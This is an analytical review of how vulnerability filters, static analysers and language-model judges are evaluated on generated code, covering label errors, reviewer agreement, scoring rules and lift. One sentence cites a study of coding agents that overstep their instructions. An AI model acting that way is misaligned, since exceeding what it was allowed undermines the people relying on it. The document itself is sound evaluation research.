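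Reviewers found 86% of the labels from the first rule correct and 92% from the second, close to the 94% they measured for SVEN, a dataset that people had labeled by hand. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, about nine times as many as SVEN. It is probably biased towards simple flaws, though, since vulnerabilities whose repair involves several functions are more likely to be left out.

None of these audits establishes that the "secure" labels are right, because that code may contain flaws nobody has noticed yet. Croft and colleagues cite an earlier study that found at least twice as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as known ones in its dataset.

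### Functions that nobody can judge alone

After removing the wrong labels, Risse and colleagues had 151 functions that really were vulnerable. In every case, they found that a reader could not tell this from the function's own code alone.

One example is a function in TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running models on small devices. The function divides a size by the number of pieces its caller requests, so the program crashes if the caller requests zero. The function's code alone doesn't show whether that can happen, because every caller might check the number first. The crash was possible here, and the flaw has a CVE.

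The researchers then took 90 functions labeled secure and tried to imagine a program in which each would be vulnerable, succeeding for 82. This is fairly easy, since many C functions crash if a caller passes them a null pointer. The datasets also consist mainly of C code, and some flaws, such as hard-coded passwords, are visible without context.

The finding still matters for filters that check inline suggestions, because these filters receive only a fragment of code. The same fragment can be safe in one program and exploitable in another, so a tester has to choose a rule for labeling it. A cautious filter will look accurate if the tester labels fragments by their worst plausible use, but it will seem to raise too many false alarms if the tester labels them by the programs where they ended up, which the filter never had access to.

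Detectors can nevertheless get high scores on isolated functions. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without the order or structure of the code. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, against 96% for the best published detector. Some words evidently occur more often in the functions labeled vulnerable, and a detector can exploit this without finding any flaws. The classifier did much worse on DiverseVul, where it scored 11%, against 48% for the best published detector.

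### Two expert reviews of generated Python

Code that a model has just written has no history of fixes, so testers often ask experts to label it. Two studies from 2026 did this for Python programs and got very different levels of agreement.

Firouzi and Ghafari used 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, ten per task. Each task targeted one CWE, and reviewers decided only whether that weakness was present. One reviewer labeled all 1,080 programs, and a second independently labeled 108 of them, one per task. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion or, if that failed, by asking a faculty expert. They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

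Lunghi and colleagues gave 50 programs written for RiskyPy tasks to two software engineering experts with seven and eight years of experience. The experts judged whether each program was secure, meaning it had no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. They agreed on 33 programs (66%).

Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

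κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, one expert called 30 of the 50 programs secure (60%) and the other called 17 secure (34%). By chance, both would say "secure" for 0.60 × 0.34 = 20.4% of programs and "insecure" for 0.40 × 0.66 = 26.4%, so chance agreement is 46.8%. The experts agreed on 66% of programs, which gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.361.

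Firouzi and Ghafari report a kappa of 0.94. If both reviewers found about 39% of programs vulnerable, they agreed on 97% of programs and disagreed on about three of 108.

Kappa can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two reviewers each find three vulnerable snippets among 100, but only one snippet is on both lists. They agree on 96 of the 100 snippets, yet kappa is 0.31. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, reports kappas slightly below zero for this reason, despite high raw agreement. A rare label cannot explain the gap between the two Python studies, since both labels were common in each.

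Much of the gap may come from what reviewers are asked to find. A reviewer looking for SQL injection knows what to search for and can stop after checking the database commands, while one who has to rule out every exploitable flaw must think of all the possible weaknesses and decide who might attack the program and what they could control. For example, a script that runs whatever shell command its user types is a serious vulnerability on a public server but may be exactly what the task requires on the user's own laptop, so two competent reviewers could label it differently.

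The disagreements fit this explanation. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two experts voted:

| | Stricter expert: secure | Stricter expert: insecure |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient expert: secure | 15 | 15 |
| More lenient expert: insecure | 2 | 18 |

The same expert was stricter in 15 of the 17 disagreements. Even if that expert had never passed a program the other rejected, the difference in strictness would have kept kappa at or below 0.51.

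Other studies also found better agreement on narrower questions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people assessed automatic bug repairs. Kappa was 0.31 when they worked independently, and between 0.53 and 0.84 for pairs who shared a written rubric. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students decided whether a tool's finding matched a documented vulnerability, and they agreed on all 50 findings. The audits of commit-based labels fall in between, because reviewers had a description of the flaw but had to work out which function was responsible. Kappa was 0.63 and 0.64 in those audits.

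However, the tasks and reviewers differed as well as the question. With only 50 programs, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Firouzi and Ghafari also report their kappa after describing how the reviewers settled disagreements, and it is unclear whether they calculated it before or after those discussions. A clean comparison would ask the same people both questions about the same programs.

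Agreement on Firouzi and Ghafari's labels was high, but each label covers only the weakness that the program's task targeted. A program labeled secure may therefore contain other weaknesses. When a scanner raised an alert about a different weakness, the researchers had no label to check it against and left it unjudged. Of the 1,080 labels, 972 depend on a single reviewer.

The broad question covers everything, but the filter's score depends on who answers it. A filter that flagged exactly the 33 programs the stricter expert called insecure would score perfectly against that expert's labels, but it would have 90% recall and only 55% precision against the other expert's.

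### Security tests and live exploits

Running the code makes judging whether it is vulnerable much less a matter of opinion. SecEvalPlus uses security tests, and BaxBench uses live attacks and counts an application as insecure if any attack succeeds.

A failed attack shows only that that particular attack didn't work. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can miss vulnerabilities. If a filter flags a flaw that no test covers, its correct alert looks like a false alarm. Tests can also fail a safe program, for example if they require a specific error message and the program rejects the hostile input in another way.

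Broken programs can also be mistaken for secure ones, because an application that doesn't start can't be attacked. Lunghi and colleagues used a scanner's alerts to repair applications written by the model Qwen2.5-72B. With one repair method, the share that attackers could exploit fell from 33% to zero, but the share that worked also fell, from 27% to zero. The method had changed the network address on which the applications listened, so neither users nor attackers could reach them. Counting only working programs avoids this error, and Lunghi and colleagues did so when they measured how well scanners detect insecure code.

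### A language model as the judge

Expert review is slow and exploits take effort to write, so testers increasingly use a language model to label code as secure or vulnerable. They give the model the code and a definition of "secure", then have people label a sample to check how reliable the model's labels are.

The two experts in the RiskyPy exercise provided a check on the judge, a version of GPT-5.1 that worked from the same definition as they did. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, for kappas of 0.463 and 0.467. Each expert agreed with the judge more than with the other expert. Where the experts agreed, the judge gave the same label for 28 of 33 programs (84.9%). Where they disagreed, it matched one expert nine times and the other eight.

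Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the judge's labels fall within the range of disagreement between the experts. That is fair, but the experts agreed so little that this is an easy standard to meet. The five programs on which the judge contradicted both experts are more informative. The published kappas imply that the judge passed four of the 18 programs that both experts considered insecure and rejected one of the 15 that both considered secure. Five errors are too few to prove a pattern, but if the judge does tend to overlook flaws, a filter's recall will look better than it is whenever the filter and the judge miss the same flaws.

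*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had older models judge whether code worked and compared their verdicts with test results. GPT-4's agreement with the tests had a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, and it clearly tended to approve code with bugs or missing features.

As with human reviewers, a narrower task seems to help. The judge in *CIPHER* (2026) looked only for cryptographic mistakes, from a fixed list of 58 types, and took a majority vote over several runs. On 210 outputs that experts had also checked, its agreement with them reached a kappa of 0.772. However, when a task requested the hash function SHA-256, the judge repeatedly reported code as vulnerable for also offering SHA-384 or SHA-512, although neither is insecure.

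*CIPHER* argues that such errors mostly affect absolute vulnerability rates and matter less for comparisons, because the same judge evaluates every model. This holds only if the judge errs equally often on all the code. Filtered code may differ in ways that affect the judge, for instance because the filter has already removed whatever looks suspicious and left the subtler flaws.

### When an alert counts as a catch

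Even with perfect labels, a tester has to decide whether an alert counts as finding the flaw. In Lipp and colleagues' comparison of C analysers, the best tool's recall ranged from 20% to 53% depending on which of four rules was used to decide this. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) applied eight rules.

Their test is closer than most to what a filter on pull requests does. They ran five free analysers on 815 commits that had contributed to known vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects, rather than on finished programs. They counted a file or function as vulnerable if both the original commit and the later fix had changed it, so their labels have the same weaknesses as other labels based on fixes.

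The table shows the share of commits that two of the analysers detected under each rule. Flawfinder, unlike CodeQL, only matches simple patterns in the text. The columns for functions cover only the 697 commits in which the researchers could identify a vulnerable function.

| What counts as a detection | Flawfinder, files | Flawfinder, functions | CodeQL, files | CodeQL, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
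| Any alert in at least one vulnerable place | 89% | 52% | 76% | 46% |
| An alert of the right type in at least one | 62% | 38% | 31% | 11% |
| Any alert in every vulnerable place | 83% | 43% | 68% | 38% |
| An alert of the right type in every one | 59% | 31% | 25% | 8% |

A tester could truthfully report that CodeQL detected 76% of these commits or 8%, depending on which alerts count. The rule for counting alerts also affects the comparison between tools. At function level, Flawfinder is only six percentage points ahead of CodeQL if any alert counts, but it detects more than three times as many commits if the alert has to match the type of vulnerability.

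Some of these detections are luck. Charoenwet and colleagues report that at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability, so a rule that accepts any alert in the right function overstates what the tool found. The share of false detections isn't necessarily 76%, because one function can have several warnings and only one has to be relevant.

Requiring an alert to name the right type of weakness rules out some chance matches, but how many depends on how broad the types are. Charoenwet and colleagues grouped weaknesses by CWE "pillar", the highest level of MITRE's catalogue. One pillar, improper control of a resource through its lifetime, covered 538 of the 815 commits. It includes both using a variable before giving it a value and using memory the program has already released, so a warning about one would match a vulnerability caused by the other. Matching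 exact CWE numbers would be stricter, perhaps too strict, since two people can reasonably file the same flaw under different numbers.

Matching by line looks more precise, but it requires knowing which line is at fault. Many testers would use the lines that the fix changed. In *SBVUL* (2026), a language model proposed which statements an attacker could exploit in 200 vulnerable functions, and researchers reviewed its proposals. The fixes had changed only 37% of the 380 marked statements. In 113 functions they had changed none, often because the developers had inserted a check above the dangerous operation. An alert on that operation would be correct, but a tester who compared it with the changed lines would record a miss.

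*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) shows how file-level and line-level scoring can conflict. An analyser produced 35 findings on a vulnerable version of Firejail, a program that isolates other software on Linux. Three were in the files that the researchers scored, so the analyser had hits at file level. None of the three was on a line that the fix had changed, so it had no hits at line level.

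Functions are a compromise, but a flaw can span more than one. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a flaw in FFmpeg that developers fixed in one function, although the harmful operation is in another. According to Risse and colleagues, the two were in different functions for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities in that study. If only the repaired function counts, an analyser that correctly reports the harmful operation gets no credit.

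Another way to rule out lucky hits is to run the tool again after the fix and see whether the alert disappears. In the Java comparison by Li and colleagues, this check removed 16 of SpotBugs's 17 detections. Ding and colleagues built the check into their scoring: they give a detector the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function, and credit it only if it flags the first and passes the second.

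Scoring a model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code can change its result considerably. Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, an open model from 2024, on BigVul. It flagged the vulnerable version in 77% of BigVul's pairs, which would normally count as its recall. But in more than half of those pairs it also flagged the repaired version, so it classified both versions correctly in only 35% of all pairs.

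The rule can be unfair to a filter that looks for insecure practices. Suppose a program copies text with a function that doesn't check the text's length, and the developers fix the flaw by adding a check beforehand. A warning about the function was relevant before the fix, but it would count as a coincidence under the rule if it remained afterwards, as it probably will because the call is still there.

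It can also be difficult to tell whether two alerts are the same. *A Study of Static Warning Cascading Tools (Experience Paper)* (2023) describes the problem of tracking warnings from one version of a program to the next. Adding code above a flagged line changes that line's number, and developers sometimes add a line identical to the flagged one. A tester who compares only line numbers may therefore think an old warning has disappeared and a new one has taken its place.

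An alert's disappearance is useful evidence only when the tester already knows that the code had a flaw and that the change fixed it. The D2A dataset instead used disappearance to create its labels, counting a function as vulnerable if an alert vanished after a commit that seemed to fix a bug. Croft and colleagues found that only 29% of these labels were correct, because most of the commits were not security fixes and most of the alerts had been false.

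The remaining option is to read the alert and compare it with a description of the vulnerability. The two doctoral students always agreed on whether an alert matched. The same study, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, used a language model to do this matching for its main results. The model agreed with the students on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected a match in the other two. The researchers also checked every match the model accepted and found one mistake. They did not check all of its rejections, so the tools' scores in that study may be slightly too low.

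## How many vulnerabilities in generated code are caught

Firouzi and Ghafari checked CodeQL and Semgrep against their own expert labels for 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers had labelled 39% of the programs vulnerable, after GPT-4o had criticised and revised its own code. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its flags were correct. Semgrep flagged 54% of them, but only 52% of its flags were correct.

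### How Semgrep's errors cancel out

The published percentages are enough to rebuild approximate counts for both tools:

| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, flagged | 143 | 227 |
| Vulnerable, passed | 278 | 194 |
| Secure, flagged | 71 | 210 |
| Secure, passed | 588 | 449 |

Semgrep passed 643 programs (60%), and the reviewers judged 659 (61%) to be secure. The totals are close because the 194 vulnerable programs that Semgrep passed nearly offset the 210 secure ones it flagged. Many studies use a scanner to estimate what share of a model's code is insecure. That estimate can be about right even when more than a third of the individual verdicts are wrong. The errors don't offset each other when the scanner is used as a filter, because a filter acts on each program separately.

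Firouzi and Ghafari also report that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers' labels. However, the tools' recall and precision imply about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep. Neither difference can be explained by rounding, and together they change which tool matched the reviewers more often. The recall and precision figures are probably more reliable, since they are consistent with the share of programs that each tool flagged.

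Running both tools catches only slightly more vulnerable programs than running the better one alone. One tool flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs, the other flagged 54%, and both flagged the same 30%, so at least one tool flagged 34 + 54 − 30 = 58%. A filter that blocked code whenever either tool flagged it would miss 42% of the vulnerable programs, and about half of the programs it blocked would not be vulnerable. If the filter required both tools to agree, 76% of the programs it blocked would be vulnerable, but it would miss 70% of the vulnerable programs.

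One flaw the scanners missed was in a check meant to restrict redirects to a single website. The check compared the address with a pattern but never looked at the host name separately, so a crafted address could still send the visitor to another site. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure. This kind of flaw is hard for a pattern rule to detect because the code does contain a check.

### Lift: whether a flag says anything

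Lunghi and colleagues, whose recall figures for Semgrep and Bandit varied greatly between benchmarks, also measured how often the tools' flags were correct. The table covers all the working programs from their three models, and any alert counts as a flag.

| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 0.95 |
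| SecEvalPlus, Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 0.99 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 1.21 |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% | 1.05 |
| BaxBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 1.11 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 0.94 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 1.06 |
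| RiskyPy, Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 1.06 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 1.05 |

Lift, in the last column, is precision divided by prevalence. It measures how much more often flagged programs are insecure than programs in general. A lift of 1 means a flag carries no information.

Over three runs on BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced 166 working applications, and attacks succeeded against 68 of them (41.0%). The analysers flagged 57 applications, of which 22 were exploitable (38.6%). A random selection of 57 applications would contain about 23 exploitable ones on average. The lift is 38.6 / 41.0 = 0.94, so the flags were no better than random selection at identifying exploitable applications.

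There is another way to calculate the same number:

lift = precision / prevalence = recall / share of programs flagged

The analysers' recall of 32.4% in this version is misleading on its own, because they flagged 34.3% of all the working applications. They flagged so many partly because the alert about BaxBench's required network setting appears on both secure and insecure applications.

On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 90 of the 96 insecure programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, but also 99 of the 115 secure ones.

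Lift can understate how well a tool performs in a case like this, because its maximum is low. Recall can't exceed 100%, so a tool that flags 89.6% of programs can't have a lift above 1 / 0.896, or 1.12, even if it never misses a flaw. High prevalence also limits lift. When 87.3% of programs are insecure, as with the smaller Qwen model on SecEvalPlus, lift can't exceed 1.15. Random labelling errors push lift towards 1 as well, and RiskyPy's labels come from a judge that agreed only moderately with the experts.

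Lunghi and colleagues conclude that flags are barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code. That is fair for their tools and tasks but too broad for static analysis in general. Among the GPT-4o programs, those flagged by CodeQL were about 1.7 times as likely to be vulnerable as the programs overall (a lift of 0.67 / 0.39), and those flagged by Semgrep were about 1.3 times as likely.

The setup was also narrow, using 225 untuned Semgrep rules from a public set and only Bandit's more serious alerts. It left out CodeQL, which is too slow to scan after every line of code, as the researchers wanted. Some results also rest on very few programs. The lift of 1.21 on SecEvalPlus comes from 12 flagged programs, nine of them insecure, compared with about seven expected by chance. Those 12 come from three runs of the same tasks, so some are probably near-duplicates.

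### Newer models and other languages

*SecReason* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) tested Semgrep on code from six recent open-weight models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 173 tasks covered Python, JavaScript, Java, C and C++, and security tests again determined which programs were insecure. The models produced 888 working programs, of which 324 failed at least one security test. Semgrep's standard rules caught 36.7% of the insecure programs. Of the programs the rules flagged, 59.8% were insecure, about 1.6 times the rate among all working programs.

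The researchers then had an AI agent write new rules based on code from two of the six models. On all 888 programs, the new rules reached 99.7% recall and 98.2% precision. Four of the models had contributed nothing to the rules, but all six had solved the same tasks, so this result doesn't show how well the rules work on new tasks. When Han and colleagues based the rules on a random half of the tasks instead, recall was 97.0% on that half and 7.0% on the other.

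The new rules were evidently fitted to typical wrong answers to those tasks. Testing them on other models' code didn't reveal this, probably because different models make much the same mistakes on the same task. A filter with tuned rules therefore needs to be tested on new tasks as well as new models. The 7.0% is far below the standard rules' result on the full set.

Han and colleagues also ran Semgrep on existing code, with vulnerable samples from Meta's Purple Llama project and harmless ones from Rosetta Code, a site of solutions to programming problems. Semgrep found 68% of the vulnerable samples in Python, 26% in C and about 10% in Java and JavaScript. One likely reason for the differences is the number of rules Semgrep had for each language, which was 425 for Python and 17 for C, although it had 252 for JavaScript and still found few of the vulnerable samples. Most of the evidence here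 comes from Python, so it may overstate how well Semgrep works across languages.

Scanners can miss more vulnerabilities in unfinished code, which is what an inline filter has to scan. In the same collection, Semgrep found 79% of the vulnerable Python samples that were complete, but 39% of those that were cut off and no longer parsed properly. Scanning each finished statement separately raised the 39% to 54%. The complete and incomplete samples were different pieces of code, so some of the gap could have other causes.

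Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) reported the largest of these tests in *SPLASH*. They collected 38,774 working programs, mostly in Python and mostly from open models, of which 14,495 failed a security test. Four free analysers, including Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. This is a lift of about 1.1, meaning that flagged programs were about 1.1 times as likely to be insecure as programs in the whole set.

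An alert counted only if it identified the right family of weakness, a stricter rule than the one Lunghi and colleagues used. Some of the security tests also checked for requirements that were not in the prompt. Of the tasks on CWE-770, where a program uses resources without a limit, 98% tested for a limit that the prompt never mentioned. An analyser had little basis for detecting that the limit was required, so a miss on such a task may reflect a problem with the test more than a weakness in the tool.

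Rahman and colleagues also compared each model's repeated attempts at the same task. For 86% of the insecure programs, every other working attempt by the same model at the same settings was insecure too. Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of programs from different tasks would. The 1,080 GPT-4o programs came from 108 tasks, so they may give little more information about recall than 108 independent programs.

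Most of the insecure code in these tests came from models much weaker than the best available. On 80 of the tasks, 6% of working programs from Claude Opus 5 and 8% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for the open models on the full set. Recall is harder to measure on the strongest models' code because so few of their programs are insecure. It could well be lower if those models avoid the obvious mistakes that scanners catch most easily.

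### Commercial reviewers on pull requests

Language-model reviewers could in principle catch much of what the scanners miss. In Gnieciak and Szandala's comparison on small C# projects, language models outperformed static analysers mainly through higher recall. Tests of commercial review products have given less clear results.

*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested the preview version of Copilot's reviewer available in February 2025 on seven sets of deliberately vulnerable code, submitted as pull requests. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style, and didn't identify any of the known vulnerabilities by name. On WebGoat, a web application that OWASP wrote to teach people about security flaws, it reviewed 1,011 files and left one comment, about a typo.

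This study is a weak test of recall. Developers don't normally submit a whole application of a thousand files as one change, and a reviewer might reasonably give up on it. Size can't fully explain the missed flaws, though, because Copilot also missed those in three small test cases of nine to eleven files. The study has no clean code for comparison and gives no recall figure. Its method section describes a comparison with CodeQL, but the results don't include one. The code was also written by people, not models. Copilot's output varied between attempts. On one project it made no comments at first and seven when asked again, a few of them relevant to security.

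The result comes from an early preview. GitHub has since changed the product considerably, including by running CodeQL on its coding agent's work by default, so the result may not apply to Copilot in late 2026.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a current product more carefully. The researchers gave CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial code-review tool, 31 pull requests that each introduced a vulnerability or left one partly fixed. They counted a "block" when CodeRabbit reported a security problem of critical or major severity, then checked separately whether it had described the right vulnerability.

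CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 pull requests (77%) but identified the right flaw in only 16 (52%). In one case, a user of an automation platform could resume another project's saved session by supplying its identifier. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the web page displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the serious flaw in place.

Both percentages depend on where the cases came from. Chen and colleagues had found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities with PRGuard, a reviewer they built themselves, and took the other 19 from the history of open-source projects. Separating the two groups changes the picture:

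| | Pull requests | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified the flaw | PRGuard with DeepSeek identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From project histories | 19 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Found with PRGuard | 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

PRGuard and CodeRabbit did equally well on the 19 cases that PRGuard had not helped to select. All of PRGuard's advantage comes from the other 12. The researchers found those 12 with a version of PRGuard that ran on a different model, GPT-5.5, and they acknowledge that the selection favours that version. The version in the table shares the rest of the design, so it may have benefited too. For CodeRabbit, 12 of 19 (63%) is probably a fairer estimate than 16 of 31, though with 19 cases the margin of error is more than 20 points either way.

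CodeRabbit blocked none of six clean pull requests. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer that wrongly blocked a third of clean requests would still pass all six about 9% of the time.

CodeQL did much worse on the same 31 cases. Its security queries applied to 21 of them, but it identified none of the vulnerabilities. Many of the cases involved a missing check, such as whether a user owns the record they ask for, and the evidence was sometimes in files that the pull request didn't change. CodeRabbit also missed all seven flaws that required looking outside the changed files, but it identified 16 of the other 24.

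Access to the whole project doesn't necessarily let a filter find the vulnerability. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent twice on each of seven vulnerable changes and let it search the repository freely. Codex identified the flaw in three of the four cases where the evidence was in the files being changed. In the other three cases, the evidence was in similar code elsewhere in the project. Codex blocked the change in four of the six runs on those cases but never named the real problem. The researchers chose the seven cases deliberately, so the counts illustrate the difficulty but don't estimate Codex's recall.

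The pull requests in this test contained code from existing projects, and the researchers didn't select for model-written code, so it's unclear whether CodeRabbit would do better or worse on an agent's changes. Agents may leave out the same checks that people forget, but they may also produce larger changes to review.

### Model reviewers on model-written code

Two studies from 2026 gave generated code to language-model reviewers and got very different results, 79% and 21%.

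The higher figure, 79%, comes from *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). Blain and Noiseux returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked for a security review. The models called 70 of the programs vulnerable. But the test included no secure programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large scored 100% on 17 programs, and the test can't show whether it recognized the vulnerabilities or would have called any program vulnerable.

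A further problem is that Blain and Noiseux labelled programs as vulnerable or not using an analyser from Cobalt AI, the company they founded. It used a mathematical solver to look for input values that would cause a fault, such as a number so large that a size calculation overflows. The solver can prove that such a value exists, but not that an attacker could get it into the program. The researchers also report that six other analysers caught only two of 90 flaws proved this way, both through alerts about something else. This test is circular because Cobalt's tool had found every flaw in the set. It shows that common scanners overlook this kind of overflow, but it doesn't fairly measure their recall on generated code.

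The lower figure comes from Rahman and colleagues, who used security tests to determine which programs were vulnerable and included secure programs in the sample. They gave 3,506 working programs to GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, and compared it with other detectors at the same false positive rate, which they set at 12% to match the static analysers. Fixing the rate prevents a detector from gaining recall by flagging more programs.

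| Detector | Insecure programs flagged, with 12% of secure programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Four static analysers | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, yes-or-no answer | 27% |
| Audit pressure | 32% |
| Audit pressure and the analysers | 37% |

Audit pressure is the researchers' own method. A model reads a finished program twice, once with instructions to review its security and once to review its style. The method measures how much less likely the model is to reproduce each part of the code in the security review than in the style review. A large difference suggests that the model would have written that part differently for security reasons.

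A much smaller and older Qwen model surprisingly beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison probably disadvantages GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed the lines it flagged as vulnerable without confidence scores, whereas the Qwen model gave a probability, so the researchers could choose its threshold. The 21% result applies to one way of using GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different prompt or a request for confidence scores might change it.

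The tests' unstated requirements also affect how many vulnerabilities are caught, because a reviewer can't tell that a program breaks a rule nobody wrote down. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on tasks where these requirements mattered less. In one, the researchers gave it several programs that a model had written for the same coding task, some secure and some not. The program it rated safest was secure 68% of the time, compared with 53% for a random choice. A hidden requirement applies equally to every program in the group, so it affects a ranking less than a verdict on each program.

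In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the vulnerable statement in each of 398 programs known to be insecure, and its first choice was correct in 70% of them. These were easier cases, because the set included only flaws that a static analyser had also located. Most of the insecure programs in the wider sample had no analyser alert to confirm where the flaw was.

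## Which kinds of weakness are covered

A filter's recall can vary widely between kinds of weakness, which an overall figure doesn't show. A filter with 70% recall might catch about seven in ten of every kind, or it might catch every hard-coded password and no missing permission checks. The second filter would leave a serious gap for a website with user accounts.

### How averaging changes the score

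Suppose a tester runs a filter on 100 vulnerable snippets from three classes, with these invented results:

| Class | Snippets | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded password | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| SQL injection | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Missing authorization | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 69 | 69% |

If every snippet counts equally, recall is 69%. If every class counts equally, it is (90 + 50 + 0) / 3, or 47%.

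The average by case depends on the mix of classes:

overall recall = sum over classes of (share of snippets in the class × recall for the class)

In the example, the overall catch rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% = 69%. If another tester used 10 hard-coded passwords, 30 SQL injections and 60 missing authorization checks, the same filter would catch 24%. The average of the three class rates would still be 47%.

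The average by class depends on how the tester divides the classes. Splitting the first class into passwords and encryption keys, each with 90% recall, would raise the average from 47% to 58%. Small classes also have a lot of influence on the average, as in the OWASP Benchmark. The 0% for missing authorization comes from only ten snippets, and a filter that catches a quarter of such flaws would still miss all ten about 6% of the time.

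A table with the counts for each class avoids most of this problem. Readers who know roughly how common each weakness is in their own code can put those shares into the formula.

### What a filter needs to see

Pattern rules can find some weaknesses that are visible in a line or two of code, such as a hard-coded password or a call to a weak hash function. They can also detect some omissions. For example, Semgrep has a rule for cookies set without the usual security options, and the rule only has to check the line that sets the cookie.

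Detecting many injection vulnerabilities requires data-flow analysis across several functions. For example, one function may read a customer's name from a web form that anyone can fill in, and another may put it into a database command. The second function would look the same if the name came from a fixed list inside the program.

Other weaknesses depend on the application's rules. An online shop that doesn't check quantities might accept an order for minus three chairs and pay the customer for them, even though every line of its code may be ordinary arithmetic. Authorization flaws also depend on the rules, since a page that shows a record to any visitor is correct for a public catalogue but a serious flaw for medical files. Lunghi and colleagues write that pattern rules cannot detect business logic flaws or missing authorization checks. A model judge can, but it has to be given the rules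 or infer them.

These differences don't correspond neatly to CWE numbers. An SQL injection can fit in a single function or stretch across five files, and both count as CWE-89. A filter may have high recall for SQL injection in short snippets and much lower recall in a large project.

### Listed classes, existing rules and working rules

Product pages and surveys often list the weakness types that a tool supports. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers, lists the tools that can detect each CWE type but does not test how well they do it. A tool that supports a weakness type will still miss a flaw of that type unless it has a rule that is switched on, can process the code and matches the form the flaw takes.

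Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, compared six analysers' lists of supported weaknesses with 320 real vulnerabilities in programs written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The vulnerabilities belonged to 84 CWE types, 53 of which had no support in any of the six tools.

All six tools missed more than 90% of the vulnerabilities, but for different reasons. Semgrep found four of the 320, a respectable result given that its listed types covered only 11 of them. LockBud, an academic tool for memory and concurrency bugs, found one. It crashed on 55 programs, and 199 vulnerabilities were outside its listed types, which left at least 66 that it should have been able to detect. Adding rules for more types might help Semgrep, but LockBud would mainly benefit from more reliable rules for the types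 it already lists.

Missing rules can also make comparisons between tools unfair. *SAGA* (2026), which presents a new analyser, acknowledges that competing tools may have missed vulnerabilities only because they had no rules for those types. The researchers wanted to write the missing rules, but doing so for four tools and 108 vulnerabilities was too much work, so they used a sample of 38.

The list of rules changes between versions as well. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* records the queries that different CodeQL releases ran on C and C++ code. The 2021 release had no query dedicated to use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already freed, but the 2024 release had one. A claim that CodeQL covers this weakness therefore needs a version number.

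Even an active rule may not be applied to all of the code. In the same study, 79% of Semgrep's scans produced messages about parsing problems or timeouts, although every scan reported success. A tester who recorded only whether the scan had finished would treat the lack of an alert as a result for all of the code, even though Semgrep may have analyzed only part of it.

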